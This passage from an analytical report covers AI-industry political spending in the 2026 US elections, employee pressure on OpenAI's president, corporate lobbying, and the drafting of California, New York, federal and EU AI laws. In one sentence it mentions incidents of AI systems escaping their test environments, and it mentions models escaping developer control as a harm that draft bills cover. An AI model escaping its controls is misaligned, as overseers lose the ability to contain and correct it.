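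### The revolt over Brockman's donation

The dispute at OpenAI concerned the personal money of its president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife Anna would give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in early 2026. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), they did not make the second payment.

In February 2026, after Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, Lehane told employees in a memo that OpenAI would not make similar donations anytime soon. He told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). In May, employees pressed him at a meeting about OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. On June 1, the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which stated that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity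 and that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI.

Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here." He said he had no plans to give more "at this time." The public learned of his decision only at the end of September. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff with his decision.

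The dates mostly support that account. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also describes a wider backlash, including a letter in which more than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to reject the network's money. But the workers wrote it months after Brockman's message, so it can't have caused his decision. The best-known act of the revolt was seven OpenAI employees' donation of more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. Those donations became public in July, so they can't have caused his decision either.

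It is less clear when Brockman made up his mind. He had already missed the promised date before the May meeting, so employees may have reinforced a decision he was already leaning toward. Stan noted that he had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending. However, Brockman's message refers to the effect on staff, which is better evidence of his reasons than most outsiders get.

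### When pressure works

Employees have most power when many of them can credibly threaten to leave at once, and they can use it to protect a leader as easily as to restrain one. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, hundreds of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Many also had shares whose value depended on the company surviving.

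Smaller protests can succeed if giving in costs little money. Maven was a minor contract for Google, and Brockman saved $25 million by agreeing with his critics. Both demands were also simple, and one company or person could meet them. A demand that OpenAI support a particular safety bill would be harder to enforce, because managers could endorse the bill publicly while privately asking for amendments to weaken it.

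Google later resisted staff pressure when more was at stake. In 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned in July 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, Mission Local reported. His resignation attracted wide attention, but Google could cope with losing one researcher far more easily than with a strike by several thousand.

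Belfield expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which would weaken each worker's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. AI systems that can do research would have a similar effect. Departures also weaken staff pressure. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was being reckless, and Jan Leike, who led much of its alignment work, followed them in 2024. Leike now gives money to Public First, but he can no longer press OpenAI's leaders as an employee.

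## What AI money achieved in the 2026 US elections

The 2026 elections were the first in which large AI-funded networks campaigned against each other. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, and Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, each spent more on one Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race, and a candidate neither had backed won. OpenAI's employees may have cost Leading the Future a $25 million payment, but by then the network had already raised about three times that much.

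### Who paid

Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million of the $80.8 million it raised. Citation Needed, which runs the Tech Influence Watch tracker, also counts $37.6 million spent on campaigning in 50 federal races. Half supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the other 22 percent, about $8.2 million, opposed Alex Bores.

The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, as NOTUS reported, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in its federal filings. The $125 million includes affiliated nonprofits. By April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

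Public First's spending is easier to trace than its donors. It campaigns for Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC, which had spent $18.5 million by December 1, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Public First's Republican arm had spent another $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Citation Needed's *Public First* gives a lower combined total of $23.3 million across 14 races, mostly because it counts less of the spending on Bores.

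At least $24 million of the network's election money came from its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised $80 million. The nonprofit's only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which barred the use of its gifts in federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. So the public does not know who paid for most of Public First's election advertising. The network's named donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money, and several Anthropic researchers.

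Leading the Future's main donors, by contrast, are public, but some of its spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis that found the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### What the published totals count

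Published totals for the election range from $37.6 million to $250 million because they cover different groups, races and dates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, which combines $170.5 million from cryptocurrency super PACs with $79 million from AI super PACs. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports the $79 million as spending across 68 House and Senate seats.

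The $50.7 million figure comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which counted only primary spending by the two main networks. CNBC had earlier counted $44 million from the two biggest groups by the end of June.

| Total | Whose money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs | Federal races, to November 3 |
| $79 million | AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats, primaries and general election |
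| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries for Congress |
| $44 million | The two biggest AI groups | 40 House and Senate candidates, to the end of June |
| $37.6 million | Leading the Future | 50 federal races, whole election cycle |

The gap between $79 million and $50.7 million is therefore the two networks' general election spending plus everything smaller AI groups spent. These totals exclude state elections, into which AI super PACs had put more than $20 million by August, mostly from Meta and Google, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). Leading the Future also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026).

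### Alex Bores and Micah Lasher

Jerry Nadler was giving up his seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, which is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress. Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act, became Leading the Future's main target.

The advertisements said little about AI. Both sides of the dispute over AI law instead used anger about immigration enforcement to win Democratic votes. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps the immigration agency ICE. One of the network's own backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, though. Jobs and Democracy PAC answered with an advertisement claiming that "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids" were trying to buy the seat.

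In March, after $1.95 million of attack ads, a poll put Bores at 20 percent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another state assembly member. Transformer reported the poll in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. It got the poll from Public First Action, which had an interest in showing that the attacks were failing.

Most of the money arrived late. By June 4, AI groups had spent $4.2 million against Bores and $5.5 million for him, according to Transformer. Between June 8 and June 11, four Anthropic employees gave Public First more than $2.1 million, and on June 12 Public First moved $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. That PAC had spent $3 million supporting Bores by June 4 and ended up spending $15 million, about $12 million of it in the last three weeks.

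*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports final totals of $19 million spent for Bores by all the AI safety groups and $8 million spent against him by Leading the Future. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support Lasher. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

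Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep one supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, but voters chose Lasher, who also supported regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Hashim and Irwin noted that by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

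The network may still have gained from Bores's defeat. He had made AI policy the center of his career and would have entered Congress with a national base of donors who cared about it. Lasher could vote the same way as Bores on every AI bill but spend less time writing them.

### The retreat to safe seats

After New York, AI groups mostly avoided close contests. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26. Sledge found that 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Avoiding such races also makes tactical sense because they decide which party controls Congress, and a network that wants friends in both parties will anger one of them by spending heavily.

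Some of the network's spending in safe seats had little to do with its aims. Hashim and Irwin found that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

The largest exception was South Carolina. Trump had put Darline Graham in the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and she was running to keep it. American Mission (Leading the Future's Republican arm) and Building the Future (a new group that backed supporters of data centers) spent $5.2 million on her, according to later filings. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

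The table shows Sataua's figures for four of the closer races where AI groups spent money. The vote shares are from the morning after the election.

| Race | Candidate | Backed by | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
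| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Republicans backed by either network struggled, but AI was not the main reason. Democrats won control of Congress and took Republican Senate seats in Iowa, Texas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio and Kansas (Walker, 2026, *Democrat Annie Andrews Will Take Over Lindsey Graham’s South Carolina Senate Seat*).

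Graham did worse than other Republicans in her state, running about 10 points behind the party's candidate for governor (Gioino, 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*). Data centers may have contributed to that gap, but it may also have reflected that she owed the seat to her brother's name and Trump's choice of her.

Voters were clearer about data centers themselves, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These measures probably don't represent American opinion as a whole, because people tend to organize a vote where a project has already angered them. The measures also concerned land, water and electricity near people's homes, and someone can oppose a local data center without having any view on how Congress should regulate frontier models.

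### Donors lose confidence

Some donors had given up on the spending before November. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. In October, Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, said that Conway regretted giving to the group. Conway's donation had gone to its Democratic arm, Think Big, which spent 43 percent of its money attacking one Democrat, Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

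In early October 2026, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Charles 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, October 5). He was well placed to judge, since OpenAI's president, Brockman, was among the largest donors. But he also had a reason to distance OpenAI from the network, because the public had just learned that Brockman had stopped giving under pressure from staff.

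### Why a win rate misleads

Political networks often advertise how many of their candidates won. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, said after the election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

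Fairshake had 84 wins in the 92 races in those two groups, slightly fewer than it claimed, for a win rate of 91 percent. In the competitive races alone, the rate was 56 percent. Including the 74 easy races raised the rate by 35 points, even though Fairshake's money probably made no difference in any of them.

Easy wins also cost little. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, or roughly $3.9 million in total. A win rate that counts races gives each of those seats the same weight as the Ohio Senate race, where the industry spent $64 million and lost. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed losing candidates.

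Even the 10 wins in 18 competitive races do not measure the money's effect, because some of those candidates would have won without it. In Ohio, Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and took credit when he lost. Two years later the crypto industry spent more to keep him out of the Senate, and he won. Because he faced heavy crypto spending both times, something other than the money must explain at least part of the difference.

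A simple tally of wins and losses also ignores the winner's positions on AI. Citation Needed's *Elections* counts a goal as achieved when a candidate the industry supports wins or one it opposes loses. By that definition, Leading the Future succeeded against Bores in the Manhattan primary, although the seat went to a co-sponsor of his bill.

### Did the money change votes?

Political scientists have found that campaign persuasion rarely changes many votes in general elections, because most voters already prefer one party. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact in general elections was about zero. Persuasion can change more votes in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and often know little about the candidates.

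AI groups put most of their money into primaries, and some of their candidates won. In Texas, they spent more than $2.8 million supporting seven candidates, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). One of them, Chris Gober, whom an American Mission advertisement called a "MAGA warrior", won his nomination. Fortune (2026) described the results of technology-backed spending in House primaries in Illinois as mixed. None of this shows how the candidates would have done without the money, and AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

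The Manhattan result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin thinks the backlash to the attacks nearly carried Bores into Congress. But Bores also benefited from $19 million of supportive spending, which could explain much of his rise. He lost by only a few thousand votes, so the attack ads may have been enough to defeat him even if they also made him famous.

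A campaign can also win votes for a candidate without persuading voters about AI. Gober's advertisement mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", and advertisements for two former Illinois representatives praised their votes for the Affordable Care Act. Such campaigns may leave politicians grateful to the industry, but they give them no reason to think their voters want light regulation.

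### Did it deter legislators?

A network can influence politicians by frightening them, even if it changes few votes. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they pushed for AI rules without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

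Crypto's record in 2024 is the main reason to think this can work. Besides opposing Brown, Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman. All three lost. The Argument concludes that this probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose crypto rules. That is plausible but hard to prove, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has good reason to give a different explanation.

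The visible evidence from 2026 points against deterrence. Lasher called for stronger regulation after watching what happened to Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, kept supporting AI safety rules after the White House pressured him to drop a transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money, won his June race for the state senate, and said he would continue his work there. But both men had already committed to the issue. Deterrence would mostly affect politicians who had not yet decided whether AI was worth the trouble, and they rarely appear in news stories.

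The threat also became less credible. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against another candidate, according to press coverage reposted by Encode AI. The group has spent a significant sum attacking only one candidate, and legislators will not fear it for long if they think it won't attack anyone else.

### Did it provoke a backlash?

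The backlash is easiest to see among donors. Public First Action's organizers said anger at spending against supporters of AI regulation had helped them raise their $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Fundraisers have an interest in saying so, but other groups' spending supports the claim. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations in October and had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

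Candidates including Andrews, Fiefia and Lasher also used the industry's money against it. Leading the Future had hoped to make AI regulation a risky subject for politicians, but its spending gave several of them an issue to campaign on. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

There is less evidence that ordinary voters punished candidates for taking AI money. In an NBC News poll from March, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. Voters who dislike AI may still choose a senator based on prices or health care.

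Anger at the super PACs is also hard to separate from anger at AI itself. Data centers, fears about jobs and the summer's incidents of AI systems escaping their test environments would have turned people against the industry even without the super PACs' advertising. Hashim, who had expected Leading the Future to dominate the midterms, concluded that the group's worst mistake was failing to anticipate this hostility.

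### How the networks read the result

The ballot measures and South Carolina fit Public First's description of the November results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" better than its own record does. More than half of its money had gone to Bores, who lost. It spent about $1.6 million in Florida's 25th District, first against one of Singer's Republican rivals and then for Singer, who lost to the Democrat Leading the Future supported. Its candidate in Nebraska won, but crypto groups had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, about 50 times what Public First spent on the race.

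Leading the Future said little about its apparent success in New York. When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, the group's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. The group may also not have wanted to celebrate the election of Lasher, who had just told the AI companies he would ignore them.

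Kovacevich thought in June that it was too early to call either strategy a success or a failure. The new Congress's votes on AI will be a better test, because they will show whether the members whom the networks supported side with them.

Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Hashim expects it to regroup with a much more partisan plan for 2028. That would mean giving up on allies in both parties, just as Democrats take control of Congress.

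## Whether engagement informs AI law or bends it

The networks that spent on the 2026 elections wanted to change who writes the laws. Companies and researchers also try to change what the laws say, by lobbying, testifying, commenting on drafts and sending legislators proposed wording. When they succeed, the two common explanations are that technologists improved the law by supplying knowledge lawmakers lacked, or that they bent the rules in their own favor.

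Engagement can inform AI law and bend it toward a company's interests in the same meeting. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, quote a former congressional staffer who remembered a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and they gave Congress real expertise mixed with points that suited their employer.

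### How to tell them apart

One test is to compare what a company asked for, what changed in the text, and who gained. Suppose a draft law on frontier models accidentally covers hospital scheduling software, and an AI company points this out. If legislators correct the definition, hospitals gain at least as much as the company, and anyone can check that the old wording was wrong. If the company instead asks for a smaller fine and gets it without offering new facts, it has probably gained at the public's expense.

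Most requests are harder to classify. Several companies may want the same change for different reasons, and a legislator may have planned to make it anyway. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private, so a press release is poor evidence of what a company asked for.

Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By that definition, a company could write half a law without capturing it, as long as the public benefits. The definition covers laws that are too weak as well as laws that keep out competitors. But applying it requires agreement on what the public interest is, and the experts they interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm was the only one that came up in most interviews.

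### What experts fear and what commenters cite

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts on European or British policy. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. These were the channels of influence that experts mentioned most often:

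| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 |
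| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, but the interviews took place before the AI industry's large election campaigns. One common form of agenda-setting was telling officials that regulation would make the country lose an arms race with China. Another was moving the discussion to technical details, where companies know far more than officials.

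Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. The counts measure what worried these experts. They may be a little high for some channels because the interviewer showed everyone a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reached a more alarming conclusion. The researchers sorted the tactics that enable capture into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. However, the types include "playing victim" and hyping technology, which companies can do without changing any law. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion forum, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic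 search. The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) test the first explanation more directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by examining the evidence that companies give to officials. They collected public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files. They used language models to find the sources that each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and compared groups after adjusting for comment length.

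A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. University comments cited 2.4 times as many, civil society comments 2.3 times as many, and trade association comments 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Self-citations were common in every group, and 38 organizations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made more than half of them.

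These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence, at least in public comments. They also suggest that companies are less useful as a source of knowledge, though a citation count can miss what companies know best, such as how a model behaved in an internal test. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether the evidence changed any rules. They mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

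### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies can make their case privately through lobbyists, and the largest technology companies still spend the most. Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon spent $17.9 million, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million.

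Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives these figures for April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Together these six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the following quarter, again the most of any large technology company. That was barely more than the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

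AI companies' spending is growing much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own records early in the year, at $1.6 million and $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million from July to September, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier and 22 percent more than in the previous quarter. That would put the previous quarter at about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies total only $4.4 million, so the two groups must be counting differently.

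A company's lobbying total covers every subject it lobbies on, which for Meta includes child safety and privacy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. These totals don't show what the companies wanted. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and it favors stricter versions of both than some of its competitors do. Looking at how particular laws changed helps show what lobbying achieved.

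### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them.

In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The company wanted them to drop the new agency, stop the state from suing over poor precautions before any harm had occurred, and rely more on holding developers liable after a catastrophe. In August the legislature removed the agency, sharply limited lawsuits before harm occurs, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe to "reasonable care". Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

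Another amendment dealt with a complaint from people who release or build on open models, who worried that developers would be responsible for whatever strangers did with modified copies. The new version made anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. The complaint looks like useful information, because the original rule could have held a developer responsible for changes others made, and the new one helped small companies as well as large ones.

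The limit on early lawsuits is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would work, which was a reasonable point in 2024. But a lawsuit filed after a catastrophe comes too late for the people killed in it, and the limit also reduced the legal risk for Anthropic and every other frontier company.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the changes. OpenAI said Congress should handle the matter. Elon Musk supported it, though his company xAI would have had to comply. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that it would harm academic research and open models.

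Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener had limited the bill to expensive models partly to protect startups, so Newsom was objecting to a concession made to the bill's critics. Newsom cannot have considered the narrow scope a decisive flaw, because the main duties in the law he signed a year later applied to even fewer companies.

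That law was SB 53, which Wiener introduced in January 2025. After the veto, Newsom had asked Li and two other experts to lead a report on frontier AI. They recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, and Wiener expanded his bill along those lines in July. Anthropic endorsed it in September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following comparable federal or European arrangements. The final law allows something similar for incident reports if the state decides that a federal rule is good enough.

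SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A summer draft also required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Technology companies had long opposed mandatory audits, though it is hard to tell from outside whose request persuaded legislators.

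Most frontier companies had already promised to publish safety procedures, so SB 53 cost them little. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want laws that match what they already do, because they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits that description quite well. But the public gained too, because a company could abandon a voluntary promise whenever it liked, and now the state can sue it for breaking its published rules.

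### New York's late rewrite

Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. This version would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A first violation could have cost a company $10 million, and later ones $30 million each.

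Jack Clark of Anthropic worried publicly that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Bores replied that it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Andreessen Horowitz and several technology trade groups opposed the bill altogether.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, then sign it on the understanding that legislators will pass the changes later. Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act in December. According to press reports, her office first proposed replacing nearly all of it with the wording of California's SB 53. The compromise removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, limited the law to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept a 72-hour deadline for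 reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's, and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

The frontier companies gained from the lower fines, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Some of the changes also benefited the public by letting companies follow similar rules in both states. But companies could have done that without a $1 million limit on fines, and it is hard to see what technical knowledge could justify cutting the maximum penalty by 90 percent. Because the negotiations were private, it is difficult to say how much of this the industry won and how much Hochul wanted herself.

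### The price of overriding the states

In March 2025, before either state had passed its law, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the same, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed for a long federal ban on state regulation, the *Financial Times* reported. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in *The New York Times* that June, a few weeks before the Senate removed it.

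Supporters tried again that autumn, seeking to put similar limits in the annual defense bill, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. That attempt also failed, and on December 11 Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *The tech battles won’t slow down in 2026* (2025), Punchbowl News expected the order to lead to a high-profile legal fight.

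Since then, members of Congress have offered to override state laws only in return for federal duties:

- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Other House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
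- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would make AI companies legally responsible for taking care to avoid harm. It would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The companies that wanted preemption in 2025 were offering almost nothing in return. A year later, they would have had to accept audits or a government veto over their products to get it. This is some evidence that their influence has limits and that waiting made the terms worse for them.

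Anthropic then sent a few congressional offices its own draft bill in October 2026, which would override some state laws, including SB 53, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if it was foreseeably and imminently likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

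AI safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already in the House. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said it could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is under current law. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded that the company would update the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

The draft makes Anthropic's position look weaker than it did in June, when the company proposed a government power to block models and opposed preemption without equally strong federal rules. Anthropic still asked for outside evaluation in the draft, which SB 53 does not require. A company hoping to pass something through a divided Congress may also start with a modest bill. But Anthropic showed the draft to a few offices in confidence, and offered to change it only after a leak let critics read it.

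### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. It focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and included almost nothing about general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents obtained by *Time*. Google and Microsoft also argued that the companies using such models should carry most of the responsibility.

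After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for AI developers themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead. Mistral, with Cédric O's help, and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to widen an exemption for open models and raise the computing-power threshold for the strictest rules.

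The companies got part of what they wanted. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data, and have a policy on copyright. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must also test for serious risks, reduce them, and report incidents, even if their models are open. The fine for breaking these rules can be up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

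A code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, including Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the work on safety. More than a thousand companies, researchers and other groups took part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Birhane and colleagues argue that the code weakened with each draft, until its protections for human rights were optional.

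In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules. The general-purpose duties started on time that August, though the Commission could not enforce them with fines for another year. In November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, and the Parliament and member governments agreed to a delay in May 2026. The companies were right that the technical standards they needed to follow were late. That was a good reason to delay the rules that depended on those standards, which is roughly what the EU did, but not to pause the rest.

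### Is law too slow for AI?

People who prefer building to legislating often argue that AI changes too quickly for the law. The time from the first proposal to legal force gives a rough test:

| Measure | Proposed | Approved | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
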